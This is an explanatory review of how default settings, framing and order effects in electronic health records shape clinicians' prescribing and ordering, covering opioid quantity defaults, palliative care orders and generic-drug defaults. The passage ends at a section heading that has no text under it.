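# How defaults, framing and presentation order affect the decisions of physicians and other experts

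## What defaults, framing and order effects are, and why expertise might protect against them

Defaults, framing effects and order effects are ways that the presentation of a choice changes what people choose, even though the options and facts stay the same. Much of the research on them concerns consumers, employees and members of the public. Physicians, forensic examiners and other trained professionals also work from forms, menus and files that someone else has laid out, and it is unclear how much their training protects them from these effects.

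A surgeon sending a patient home after an operation opens the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which clinicians read patient data and enter prescriptions, and types the name of an opioid painkiller. The quantity field already reads 12, but she can change it. In 2017, a seven-hospital academic health system in the United States changed this preset quantity from 30 to 12 because 12 tablets cover one tablet every six hours for three days (Coppersmith, Sznol and colleagues, 2024, *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions*). NEJM Journal Watch describes two emergency departments in California, one with a preset quantity of 12 and the other with 20.

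That screen's choice architecture is the way it presents the options, as distinct from what the options are. The 12 is a default, the value that takes effect unless the person changes it. An empty box that the surgeon had to fill before continuing would require an active choice. The default can make a large difference. In an online experiment on organ donation by the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 82% of participants agreed to donate when donation was the default, 79% when they had to choose for themselves, and 42% when the default was not to donate (figures repeated in White 2021, *The Limits of Defaults*).

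A framing effect is a change in judgment that comes from describing the same facts in different words or numbers. Last, Buttenheim and colleagues write in *Systematic review of clinician-directed nudges in healthcare contexts* that doctors prefer a riskier treatment when its outcomes are described as lives lost rather than lives saved. An order effect is a change in judgment that comes from presenting the same items in a different sequence. It is called primacy when the first items count for more and recency when the last ones do. Anchoring occurs when a number or answer seen earlier pulls a later estimate toward it.

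A default can also work as an anchor, which means that it may influence a surgeon who overrides it. She might reject 12 and write 15 where an empty box would have drawn 20 from her. The records that Coppersmith and colleagues analysed fit this pattern: in 2021 fewer than a quarter of prescriptions matched the default, yet the average had come down from the equivalent of 32 tablets in 2017 to 21. (They had no comparison group, and opioid prescribing was falling across the state in those years, so the default need not explain all of the drop.)

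None of these effects requires a false statement. The 12 in the box is not a claim about the patient, and "ninety in a hundred survive" is as true as "ten in a hundred die". A professional who checks every statement on the screen for accuracy will therefore find no errors.

### Why people keep the default

Researchers usually give three reasons why people stick with defaults: switching takes effort, the default seems like a recommendation, and people judge the other options against it. More than one reason can apply at once, and they lead to different predictions about experts.

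Overriding a default takes physical effort, such as clicking and typing, and the mental effort of settling on a better value. Expertise should reduce the mental effort, since an experienced surgeon has a fair idea of what her patient needs, but she still has to do as much clicking and typing as a novice for every prescription. If effort is the main reason people keep defaults, experts should override them readily when the stakes are high and the change is easy, and accept them when tired or busy.

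People may also take the default as advice, assuming that whoever set it thought it a good choice. A physician then has less reason to defer if she has better information about her own patient, and more reason if she trusts the committee that chose the default. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025), in *Communicating through Defaults*, found both influences in laboratory experiments. People's willingness to accept a default depended on how good their own information was and how closely their interests matched those of the person who set it. People also followed defaults more often than they accepted equally informative advice, which suggests that defaults do not work only as advice.

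The remaining explanation is that people treat the default as a reference point, behaving as if they already had that option and judging the alternatives as gains or losses relative to it. If the default is 12 tablets, a physician who prescribes 20 has to justify eight extra, whereas if the default is 30, the same prescription looks restrained. The default should influence experts who work out their answer while looking at the screen, but not those who arrive with a settled one.

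Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, tried to separate the three. They asked adults from an online panel to imagine that a contractor had fitted their renovated home with either cheap incandescent bulbs or efficient but expensive fluorescent ones, and now offered to swap them for the other type with no charge for labour. In the first experiment, with 190 people, 43.8% chose incandescent bulbs when those were already installed and 20.2% when the fluorescent ones were. The thoughts participants listed before choosing predicted who kept the default, but their ratings of how easy the default was, or of what the contractor seemed to want, did not. People listed more arguments for the installed bulb, and listed them earlier. The researchers suggest that people think of reasons for one option at a time, starting with the default, and that the reasons they recall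 first make it harder to recall the others.

To test this, a further experiment with 126 people fixed the order in which participants listed their reasons. When they listed reasons for the installed bulb first, the two default groups differed by 39 percentage points. When they listed reasons against it first, the gap fell to 7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Dinner and colleagues conclude that reversing the order eliminates the default effect, but it seems at least as natural to say that the reversed order offset it. If the two effects simply add up, the figures imply that each was worth between 16 and 23 points. The default effect may therefore have been about as large as in the first experiment, but countered by an order effect of similar size.

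Evidence from other settings doesn't point to a single cause. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants and found that, for yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised its uptake by 27 points on average. Ten datasets showed no significant effect, and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Two coders rated how strongly each study's design would trigger each of the three causes. The effect was larger where the default looked like a recommendation or the status quo, while ease made no detectable difference. But few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out, which can differ greatly in real life. Chile, for example, at one point replaced a tick-box for declining organ donation with a notarized statement.

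Some evidence against this comes from *Default as advice*, a survey experiment with 1,076 Dutch respondents. Preselecting an option in a hypothetical pension decision moved choices by 19 to 28 points, and by 11 to 22 points when the preselection carried no implied advice. The difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute at least part of the remaining effect to people taking the path of least resistance. However, removing the advice leaves both the reference point and the effort of switching in place, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

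### The case that expertise protects, and the case that it does not

Experts might resist these effects because they understand the options, and so have less need of a hint, and because they have probably formed preferences by choosing among those options many times. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis they could not test, that defaults have less influence on people with strong preferences. They add that people who consider a decision important will make the effort to decide properly. Professional duty would give physicians a reason to make that effort, since they are responsible for what they sign. Feedback should help too. The economist John List found that the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because you own it, nearly vanished among highly experienced traders.

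The most direct evidence that expertise protects against default effects comes from *Are experienced people affected by a pre-set default option* (Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues, 2011), which cites List's result. The experiment ran on the registration page for a conference of environmental economists, who would be expected to know about carbon offsets. The page offered each of the 240 participants an offset for their flight, at 10 or 40 euros depending on the distance. The share who paid was 39.3% when the default was not to pay, 43.2% when the default was to pay, and 46.8% when there was no default and an answer was required. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that experience weakens default effects.

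That may be right, but the experiment is too small to be strong evidence for it. With about 80 people in each group, the 4-point difference between the two defaults has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way. The data rule out an effect as large as the 27-point average that Jachimowicz and colleagues report, but not one of 15 points, which would matter a great deal to a hospital. No group of non-economists filled in the same form, so the contrast with inexperienced people rests on studies of other choices. Buying an offset for one's own flight is also a personal decision on a topic one knows about, which is different from exercising a professional skill.

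The reasons to doubt that expertise protects against these effects are mostly about working conditions. *Influences of Software Changes on Oxycodone Prescribing*, a study of an Australian emergency department, describes a busy, changing environment that puts a heavy cognitive load on clinicians. If the effort of making a decision matters at all, it should matter there. Repetition gives practice, but it also turns a decision into a routine, and Harrison and Patel (2020), in *Designing Nudges for Success in Health Care*, note that clinicians who see too many electronic reminders develop alert fatigue. Professionals also tend to get the hard cases, and difficulty seems to increase reliance on defaults. Löfgren and colleagues cite a brain-imaging experiment in which people acted as tennis line judges with a preset call of "in" or "out", and kept the preset call more often when the ball was harder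 to judge.

Feedback is less consistent in a hospital than in a market. Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) note in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* that many patients keep unused opioid tablets. A surgeon may hear from a patient who was prescribed too few tablets but probably won't hear from one who was prescribed too many.

Expertise may protect less against defaults when a decision leaves room for discretion. A doctor quoted by Scientific American observes that the dose of an antibiotic might be fairly standard, while the number of opioid tablets can vary a lot with the patient and the kind of pain. A surgeon may know that 2 tablets are too few after a given operation and 60 too many, but have very little basis for choosing between 12 and 15. Within that range, she can accept the default number without contradicting anything she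 knows. A specialist can therefore be sure whether a patient needs an opioid but have only a weak preference about the number of tablets. Harrison and Patel recommend defaults when clinicians and patients have weakly held preferences and guidelines clearly support the default option.

This seems to be the most important consideration, because it means the question of whether experts resist defaults is too broad. The same physician could resist a default for which drug to prescribe but accept one for the quantity.

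Noticing an influence may not be enough to protect a physician from it. Last and colleagues state that choice architecture influences clinicians whether or not they are conscious of it. Consumer research, published in summary by the American Marketing Association, found that defaults still influenced people who had been told about them.

### Influence and error

A default can influence a physician without leading her into a mistake. If a competent colleague set the default at 12 tablets after working out that this suits most patients, a surgeon with no special reason to prescribe a different number does well to accept it, as she would accept the colleague's advice. This saves her time, and her patient benefits from the colleague's work.

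Most experiments on defaults compare groups. For example, one group sees a default quantity of 12 and another sees 30, and the two groups choose different quantities for similar patients. This difference proves that the default influenced their choices, but it doesn't always prove error. If only one quantity is right for a given patient, at least one group is choosing badly, but the comparison can't show which. If any quantity from 10 to 20 would do, both groups may be choosing well. To show error, a researcher needs an outside standard, such as a verified answer, a sound guideline, or what later happened to the patients.

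An active-choice group helps a little here, since it shows what people do without a default. In the organ donation experiment, 79% agreed to donate under active choice and 82% under the donation default, so most of the difference between the two defaults came from the default not to donate. But active choice is only a baseline, since physicians choosing without a default may still have bad habits.

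### How to read the numbers

Studies report the size of these effects in several ways, and the figures are easy to misread. A percentage-point change is one percentage minus another. UPI (2018) reported that after the health system in the opening example cut its default from 30 pills to 12, prescriptions for exactly 12 pills rose from 2% to 25% of the total, an increase of 23 percentage points.

An odds ratio compares odds instead of percentages. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 2% corresponds to odds of 2 to 98 and 25% to odds of 25 to 75. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of about 16, although such prescriptions became 12.5 times as common. The change in percentage that an odds ratio represents depends on the starting percentage. *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a meta-analysis of nudges meant to get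 clinicians to talk with patients about the aims of their treatment, reports an odds ratio of 2.20 for randomized trials. That would raise the share of patients who have such a conversation from 5% to about 10%, or from 50% to about 69%.

A difference-in-differences estimate is the change in a group that received an intervention minus the change over the same period in a group that did not. Bachhuber and colleagues introduced a default of 10 opioid tablets at 18 clinical sites and left 18 others unchanged. The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1% at the sites with the new default, or 15.8 points, and from 28.4% to 36.0% at the other sites, or 7.6 points. The difference is 8.2 points, and adjusting for differences between sites, prescribers and patients reduced the estimate to 7.6 points (coincidentally the same as the change at the control sites). Without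 the control sites, the default's effect would have seemed about twice as large.

The subtraction is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the intervention. Researchers cannot observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups followed parallel trends beforehand. Bachhuber and colleagues found no evidence that the trends differed.

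## Randomized trials of default settings in clinical software

When researchers assign default settings at random, they don't have to argue that two groups of prescribers would otherwise have changed in parallel. Such trials are also cheap to run in a hospital, because the software already contains a default for most orders and someone has to choose it.

### A new default every four weeks

Juan Carlos Montoy, an emergency physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and colleagues published a trial of this kind in 2020, conducted in the two California emergency departments mentioned earlier. Fernandez (2020), in *Opioid Prescriptions Affected by Computer Settings*, identifies them as Highland Hospital, a trauma centre in Oakland, where the preset was 12, and UCSF Medical Center, where it was 20.

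Over 20 weeks between November 2016 and July 2017, the researchers changed the preset at random every four weeks, to 5, 10, 15 or a blank field that the prescriber had to fill in. They did this separately for oxycodone, oxycodone with acetaminophen, and hydrocodone with acetaminophen. Prescribers could overwrite any number. According to the trial's registration, UCSF's *EMR Defaults to Nudge Opioid Prescribing*, nobody told them about the changes or the study. For comparison, the researchers also collected prescriptions from the eight weeks before and the eight weeks after, when the old presets applied. In all, they analysed 4,320 prescriptions by 104 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

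Each extra tablet in the default was associated with 0.19 more tablets prescribed (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.22), according to Healio's *Default EMR settings improve opioid prescribing practices* (2020). The figure would be 1 if prescribers always accepted the default and 0 if the default had no effect.

If a department raises its default from 5 tablets to 15, the average prescription grows by about two tablets (10 × 0.19 = 1.9). The direct comparison of those two settings showed a similar increase of 1.8 tablets (0.8 to 2.9). This average could arise in different ways. Perhaps one prescription in five follows the default completely, so that some patients get ten more tablets and the rest are unaffected, or perhaps every prescriber moves a fifth of the way towards the default.

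The effect may be even smaller than two tablets. HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020) gives a second estimate, from a model with several variables, of 0.08 more tablets prescribed for each tablet added to the default (0.04 to 0.12). At that rate, raising the default from 5 to 15 adds less than one tablet to a prescription. The old presets may explain part of the gap between the two estimates. The default of 20 existed only at UCSF and the default of 12 only at Highland, and both applied outside the randomized weeks. If UCSF's patients had more painful conditions, or its doctors tended to prescribe more tablets, a simple comparison would include that difference in the default's estimated effect.

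The same problem affects some of the individual comparisons. The six settings, including the blank field and the two old presets, formed 15 pairs. Prescribers wrote for fewer tablets with the lower default in eight pairs, and the researchers found no difference in six. In the remaining pair, prescribers wrote for 1.4 more tablets with a default of 10 than with a default of 12. A difference between the two hospitals seems a likelier explanation than clinicians rejecting a default they consider too low and writing a generous number of their own. If they did that, the default of 5 should have had an even stronger effect, but it produced the smallest prescriptions.

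The effect is also nonlinear. Clinicians prescribed 1.8 fewer tablets with a default of 5 than with a default of either 10 or 15, so raising the default from 10 to 15 seems to have made no difference.

### What the blank field adds

Comparing defaults of 5 and 20 tablets shows that the default matters, but not whether the low number reduced prescriptions or the high one increased them. The blank field helps to answer this because it made prescribers choose a number themselves. They prescribed 2.0 fewer tablets with a blank field than with a default of 20 (0.8 to 3.1), and 2.9 fewer with a default of 5 than with 20. Replacing the 20 with a blank field therefore produced roughly two-thirds of the reduction seen with a default of 5. Apparently UCSF's old default of 20 had been increasing prescriptions, and much of the reduction under the default of 5 came from removing it.

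The remaining difference of 0.9 tablets between the blank field and the default of 5 is within the margin of error, so the data are weak evidence that a low default leads prescribers to order fewer tablets than they would have chosen without one. The two-thirds figure is only a rough guide because the 20 comes from ordinary weeks at one hospital.

A blank field also does not show what clinicians would prescribe if they had never seen a default, because the prescribers in this trial may well have typed a number they remembered. They had worked with defaults of 12 or 20 before the trial, and many had probably seen a default of 5 or 15 the month before.

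### A 10-tablet default in the Bronx

Bachhuber and colleagues tested a single default for longer and on more patients. Their trial covered all 32 primary care practices and all four emergency departments of Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx, where 490 prescribers wrote new opioid prescriptions for 21,331 patients. The existing default was usually 30 tablets or blank, depending on the product. The researchers chose 10 tablets because they judged that this would last most people three to five days. They tracked prescribing from six months before the change to 18 months after it.

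They randomized whole sites instead of individual prescribers, partly so that a clinician with the new default would not influence a colleague without it. They first matched the sites on characteristics such as patient volume, then randomly chose which side of each match got the new default. With so few sites, the groups still started out unequal. The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer was already about 10 percentage points higher at the sites due to get the new default, so the trial also needed a difference-in-differences analysis.

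After adjustment, the new default changed that share by 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 9.2). The average prescription fell by 2.1 tablets relative to the control sites (0.9 to 3.3). Based on Montoy's two estimates, cutting a default from 30 tablets to 10 would reduce the average prescription by between 1.6 and 3.8 tablets, so the trials roughly agree, although a few of the 44 opioid products in the Bronx had no default to cut.

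The result for the average number of tablets per prescription is less reliable than the result for the share of prescriptions for 10 or fewer tablets. Before any adjustment, the average fell more at the control sites (from 45.1 to 34.7 tablets) than at the sites with the new default (from 32.2 to 25.3). The 2.1-tablet reduction appears only in the adjusted statistical model. The model may be right, since a small number of very large prescriptions distort the averages (half of all prescriptions before the change were for 15 tablets or fewer), but the result depends on it. Very large prescriptions don't distort the share in this way, because a prescription for 200 tablets counts the same as one for 20.

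The new default's effect on the share did not fade as prescribers got used to it, and was 2 percentage points larger after the first six months than during them. Results were also similar whether the default of 10 replaced a higher number or a blank field. The blank-field result comes from an exploratory analysis, but it is better evidence than the California trial's that a low default can lead prescribers to prescribe less than they would unprompted.

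If 10 tablets had been too few for many patients, more of them should have come back for more. About 12% of patients in both groups received another opioid prescription within 30 days, and the new default changed that share by only 0.5 percentage points (−0.7 to 1.8). Patients at the sites with the new default still received 2.7 fewer tablets in total over the month. Their total opioid dose, measured in morphine milligram equivalents, was also lower, but not significantly. Bachhuber and colleagues found no significant difference in clinic visits, emergency visits or hospital admissions. However, they had data only from Montefiore, so they would have missed patients who went elsewhere for more tablets.

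### A default order for palliative care

A default can also place an order that no clinician has asked for. In a trial published in 2024, Katherine Courtright, Scott Halpern and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a default order for a consultation with the hospital's palliative care team at 11 community hospitals in eight US states. Palliative care specialists treat the symptoms and stress of serious illness and help patients fit their treatment to their goals. The patients in the trial were at least 65 and had advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. Many people with these illnesses see a palliative specialist only at the end of life or never (Raeke 2024, *A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care*).

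Courtright described how the order worked on a podcast hosted by the physicians Eric Widera and Alex Smith. At 2 p.m. on a patient's second day in hospital, the software created the order and showed the attending physician an alert listing the criteria the patient met and explaining how to cancel. The order stayed inactive for 24 hours before it went to the palliative team. Halpern added that cancelling took no more effort than ordering a consultation normally would.

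The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which all the hospitals began with usual care and then switched to the default at different times, in random order. Under usual care, a clinician had to think of a consultation and request it. Halpern said that no hospital had wanted to stay in the usual-care group for the whole trial.

Healio's *Default palliative care orders help more patients with COPD receive consultation* (2024) reports that, among the 24,065 patients who stayed at least three days, 43.9% had a consultation under the default and 16.6% under usual care. Consultations also came more than a day sooner. The adjusted odds ratio was 5.17, though consultations were only 2.6 times as common under the default. The 27-percentage-point increase happens to match the average that Jachimowicz and colleagues calculated for yes-or-no defaults.

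Length of stay, the main outcome, differed by only about half a percent between the groups, and the data rule out a reduction of more than 3.5%. Deaths in hospital were also similar, at 4.7% and 4.2%. More patients under the default left with a do-not-resuscitate order or went on to hospice care, but the trial did not measure what patients wanted, so it cannot show whether this made them better off. Halpern said the hospice result suggested, but did not prove, that care matched patients' goals.

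Fewer than half of the patients with a default order saw the palliative team, so the average across all of them could have obscured a benefit from the consultations. The researchers therefore estimated the effect among the 27% of patients who would have had a consultation only because of the default, and found that their stays were 9.6% shorter. The estimate assumes that the default affects a patient's stay only by leading to a consultation. That assumption may not hold here, because the alert also reminded the attending physician that the patient was seriously ill.

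Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, ran a similar trial with 562 patients at 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee. Under the default, 43.9% of patients completed a palliative care visit, compared with 8.3% at the control clinics. Among the patients who died, 6 of 92 in the default group had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks of life, compared with 14 of 87 in the control group. Quality of life did not improve, but only 78 patients answered the final questionnaires, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

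### How often clinicians overrode the default

In the Bronx, 54.1% of prescriptions written with the new default of 10 tablets were for 10 or fewer, so prescribers overrode it upwards at least 45.9% of the time. Comparison with the control sites, which accounts for the starting level and the general decline in prescribing, suggests that about 46 of every 100 prescriptions would have been for 10 or fewer anyway and about 8 were because of the default. In California, the share of prescriptions for 12 tablets or fewer was highest under the old default of 12, but HCPLive's figures imply that 23.6% still exceeded it.

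Clinicians cancelled far fewer of the palliative care orders, 9.6% in the hospital trial. For just over half of the cancelled orders, they said the patient had no palliative care needs at the time. Yet without a default, clinicians had arranged consultations for only about a sixth of similar patients. If they had considered and rejected a consultation for the rest, they would probably have cancelled many more of the default orders. It seems more likely that the question often didn't come up, or that they had no strong view.

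A physician who prescribes too many tablets is responsible for the result, but the consultation order was easy to leave in place because the physician got a specialist's help and someone else did the extra work. That work fell to the palliative teams, and Courtright recalled that they were nervous and distressed beforehand. The teams also made many of the decisions about which patients to see. About 45% of patients had an order that no clinician had cancelled but never saw the team, because they went home or died first, or because the team was too busy or gave priority to others.

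In the Tennessee trial, oncology clinicians accepted the default more often than their patients agreed to a visit. The clinicians received a notification with a request for a reason if they opted out, and they opted out for 31 of 296 patients. A nurse then telephoned the remaining 265 patients to offer a visit, and 99 did not agree to one. The clinicians could accept the default by ignoring a message, whereas the patients had to make an active choice on the phone. Their interests also differed, since the patients would have to attend another appointment.

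Override rates are therefore a poor measure of a default's influence. Clinicians may accept a default because they agree with it, as most of those in the Bronx who prescribed 10 tablets or fewer presumably did. They may also override it but still choose a lower number than they would have entered in an empty box.

### Why the defaults worked, and whether they were right

Random assignment makes sicker patients or the general fall in opioid prescribing unlikely explanations for these differences, but does not rule them out. In California, 78.6% of prescriptions were for hydrocodone with acetaminophen, so most of the evidence depends on the settings randomly assigned to that one product in five four-week blocks, and an unusual month could have distorted the result for a single setting. In a stepped-wedge trial, the default always comes after usual care, so the researchers have to estimate how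 consultations were changing over time and adjust for it.

The trials provide less evidence about why clinicians accepted the defaults. A default of 5 instead of 15 changes the number that takes no effort to accept, the apparent recommendation and the reference point, and a blank field removes all three. The palliative care order also came with an alert, so it might have worked only as a reminder. In *Effect of a Default Order vs an Alert*, a trial of hepatitis C testing in hospital, clinicians ordered and completed more tests when the test was already selected among the admission orders than when an alert interrupted them to suggest it, so a reminder alone can't account for the whole effect of a default. But the preselected test also saved clicks and appeared in a form that the clinician was already filling in, so the advantage could come from convenience or from the implied recommendation.

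In *Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2023) interviewed 16 ear, nose and throat surgeons at the University of Michigan, a year after the hospital had quietly lowered its default for tonsillectomy prescriptions from 30 doses to 12. None had noticed the change, although ten had written at least one prescription for exactly 12 doses. Several of those ten were confident that the new default had not changed what they prescribed. One trainee said that people hurrying between cases don't override things, and another assumed that the number on the screen was the right amount for the operation. A senior surgeon thought that defaults could guide busy trainees in this way, "although not for me". These accounts fit both the explanation that people keep defaults to save effort and the explanation that they take them as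 advice. But the surgeons were explaining an influence they had not been aware of, so their accounts are partly guesswork.

The opioid trials collected little of the medical evidence needed to judge whether 10 tablets is a better default than 20. George (2020) notes in *Opioid Rx Drop When Default EMR Settings Change* that Montoy and colleagues did not track undertreated pain or return visits. They considered overprescribing a much greater danger than underprescribing, which is plausible, but this was an assumption of their trial, not a finding. Bachhuber and colleagues had no record of patients' pain or of whether pharmacies had dispensed the tablets.

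The researchers did find a warning sign among patients who received stronger opioids such as oxycodone, which US law restricts more tightly as schedule II drugs. The 10-tablet default raised the share of these patients who needed another prescription by 4.8 percentage points more than it did among patients receiving weaker opioids, and the share who visited an emergency department by 1.7 points more. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers had not expected the result for emergency visits. They suggest that some of these patients may have come back because their pain was undertreated, and that hospitals should consider separate defaults for stronger and weaker opioids.

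## Before-and-after studies of changed default settings

When a hospital changes a default, it usually changes it for everyone on the same day, and researchers then compare orders from before and after. These studies cover more kinds of decisions than the randomized trials do, from heart monitors to cholesterol drugs, and some report much larger effects. They are also easier to misread, because a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the default from the effects of anything else that changed around that date.

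### Two defaults for generic drugs

The University of Pennsylvania's health system has tried two defaults to get physicians to prescribe generic drugs, the cheaper equivalents of brand-name medicines. The first, in January 2012, changed the list that internal medicine clinicians saw when they searched for a drug. The old list showed brand names followed by their generic equivalents. The new one showed only generics, and physicians who wanted a brand had to click on another tab. *Using default options within the electronic health record to increase the prescribing* (2014) compared internal medicine clinics with family medicine clinics, which kept the old list. For three classes of drug combined, generic prescribing rose by 5.4 percentage points more in internal medicine (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 8.7). The difference was 10.5 points for beta-blockers, 4.0 for statins, and a non-significant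 2.1 for proton-pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid.

In November 2014 the health system made a different change, this time in every specialty. It added a "dispense as written" checkbox to the prescription screen, and patients got the generic unless the physician ticked it. *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (2016) reports that generic prescribing rose from 75.3% to 98.4% across drugs for ten common conditions.

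The second study compared prescribing only with earlier prescribing in the same system, but a gradual drift towards generics could hardly have produced an immediate jump of 23 points. The two defaults also had roughly similar room to increase generic prescribing, since internal medicine clinicians were already prescribing generics 75% to 80% of the time before the first change. The new list closed about a quarter of the gap to 100% generic prescribing, and the checkbox more than nine-tenths.

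The most likely explanation is habit. A physician who has called a drug by its brand name for twenty years will look for that name. Before November 2014, she had to click on a tab to find it, and selecting it prescribed the brand. After the redesign, she could select the brand name as usual, but her patient got the generic unless she also ticked the box. Part of the 23-point rise may therefore reflect how the system handled the same choice rather than a change in what physicians did. Still, physicians almost never ticked the box, which suggests that they seldom had a reason for wanting the brand.

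Physicians opted out of the generic default for 22% of prescriptions for Synthroid, a brand of the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, compared with about 2% of prescriptions overall. According to Penn Medicine, Synthroid's hormone levels are known to differ from those of the generic. The opt-out box was no easier to tick for Synthroid than for any other drug, so this is good evidence that physicians override a default when they have a medical reason to. However, without figures for Synthroid from before the default changed, it is hard to say how many physicians gave up the brand anyway.

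### Orders that arrive already selected

Telemetry, the remote monitoring of a patient's heart, helps some hospital patients, but doctors often order it for others who don't need it. *Effect of default order set settings on telemetry ordering* describes an academic medical centre where residents (doctors in specialty training) admitted patients using an order set, a prepared list of orders, with telemetry already selected. The hospital removed that preselection in autumn 2017 because of high rates of inappropriate use. Residents ordered telemetry for 79.1% of patients in the eight and a half months before the change and 21.3% in the seven and a half months after.

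Two other order sets at the hospital, one with telemetry preselected throughout and one without, showed no significant change, so a hospital-wide campaign or a change in the kind of patient admitted is unlikely to explain the fall. A campaign aimed only at the residents remains possible, but its effect would have had to be extraordinarily large to account for 58 points. For most of these patients, the residents seem not to have felt strongly enough about telemetry to change the default, whichever way it was set. The researchers could not determine whether the change affected patients' care or safety, so the figures don't show whether the 21% for whom telemetry was still ordered were the patients who needed it.

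Hospitals can get still better evidence by switching a default on and then off again. One hospital made checking patients' platelet counts after a transfusion the default. According to the review *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, doctors ordered the test for 7% of patients before the change, 59.4% while the default was in place, and 7.5% after the researchers removed it. A new guideline or a gradual trend would not explain why orders fell when the default was removed. The doctors also don't seem to have formed a habit of ordering the test.

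In November 2022 the University of Pennsylvania set the default supply of statins, which lower cholesterol, to 90 days in primary care. Longer supplies mean fewer refills, and so fewer chances for a patient to run out. In *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior*, Mehta, Fanaroff and colleagues (2025) compared statin prescriptions with those for levothyroxine, whose default had not changed. The share of statin prescriptions written for 90 days rose from 70.7% to 91.7%, an adjusted increase of 20.3 percentage points (18.3 to 22.2) relative to levothyroxine.

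Before the change, clinicians wrote fewer 90-day prescriptions for Black and Hispanic patients, for patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and for those in poorer neighbourhoods. Afterwards, all these gaps closed except the one between Hispanic and white patients, which shrank from 19.9 points to 6.9. Mehta and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the old gaps, including insurers' past limits on supply and clinicians' assumptions about what patients could afford. Whatever the cause, it rarely led clinicians to prescribe a shorter supply once the default was 90 days. Mehta and colleagues did not measure whether patients took more of their pills.

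### Opioid defaults while prescribing was falling

The background trend is a much bigger problem with opioids, because American doctors were already prescribing fewer of them. The Yale-affiliated health system in Connecticut cut its default from 30 tablets to 12 in May 2017. An earlier study covered the first three months, and the follow-up by Coppersmith and colleagues covers 191,379 operations over almost five years. The average prescription shrank by 35% during the follow-up, but all of that decline happened after the default was already 12. The follow-up's data begin in the month of the change, so they include no earlier period for comparison.

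Coppersmith and colleagues think that clinicians kept adapting to the new default year after year. They may be right, but over the same period the number of opioid prescriptions in Connecticut fell by 20%, from about 2.17 million a year to 1.73 million. The default's effect can't be calculated by subtracting this 20% from the researchers' 35%, because the state counted prescriptions and the researchers measured their size. The state's figures do show that doctors across Connecticut were becoming more cautious about opioids, and surgeons at Yale presumably were too.

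The distribution of prescriptions also makes it hard to attribute the whole change to the default. Prescriptions matching the default dose rose from 14.2% to 23.8% of the total, while those below it rose from 17.8% to 34.6%. A default of 12 tablets gives surgeons a reason to prescribe 12 instead of 30, but little reason to prescribe 8. The whole change is hard to attribute to the default even though some of the smaller prescriptions may have been for 12 tablets of a weaker drug, since the researchers compared doses, not tablet counts.

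Surgeons also used their own judgment about the dose. In 2021 they still exceeded the default for 60.6% of patients who already had an opioid prescription before surgery, compared with 36.9% of the others. The share of patients needing a refill within 90 days barely changed in either group.

In January 2023 a seven-hospital system, apparently the same one, cut the default further, from 12 pills to 8. Coppersmith and others presented the results at a surgical meeting, and Consultant360's *Postoperative Opioid Prescribing* reports that the average prescription fell only from 13.5 pills to 12.8. That is about 0.17 pills for each pill taken off the default, very close to the larger of the two estimates from Montoy's randomized trial in California. This time refills rose, from 23.2% of patients to 25.5%, which the researchers took as a sign that some patients had received too few pills. The study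 again had no control group.

A better way to deal with a trend is to model it. Ancker, Gossey and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing*, studied a default of 12 tablets, or three days' supply, at Weill Cornell Medicine's practices in New York. They calculated the share of new prescriptions that were for 12 tablets or fewer in each two-week period from 2015 to 2018 and fitted a line to the results. They let the line jump or change slope at two dates chosen in advance, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published its opioid guideline and when the default changed. The effect of the default is the jump at the second date.

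The average share rose 19 points, from 12% before the change to 31% after it. The fitted trend line jumped only 11 points (8.5 to 13.9) at the change, about the same for surgeons as for other doctors. Comparison with the control sites in Bachhuber and colleagues' randomized trial reduced the apparent effect by a similar proportion. An opioid study with neither a control group nor a model of the trend could therefore easily report an effect nearly twice its true size.

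That caution applies to Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*. In March 2018, an emergency department in Memphis replaced its default of 20 tablets for oxycodone with acetaminophen with a blank field. The average prescription fell from 18.2 tablets in the four months before the change to 15.4 in the four months after, and the median fell from 20 to 12. The adjusted reduction was 3.3 tablets, somewhat more than the 2.0-tablet difference Montoy found between a blank field and a default of 20. The study had no control group, and Lord and colleagues acknowledge that national and state efforts to limit opioids could have contributed to the reduction.

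Their breakdown by role partly makes up for this. Emergency physicians and senior surgeons cut their prescriptions by about five tablets, while surgical residents and the physician assistants and nurse practitioners in surgery hardly changed theirs. If doctors in Memphis had simply become more careful with opioids, surgical residents in the same department would probably have become more careful too. Lord and colleagues suspect that the old default had shaped these residents' habits, since senior surgeons treating similar patients prescribed less once it was removed. Seniority made little difference among emergency physicians, with attending physicians cutting 4.9 tablets and residents 5.1.

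### Does announcing the change matter?

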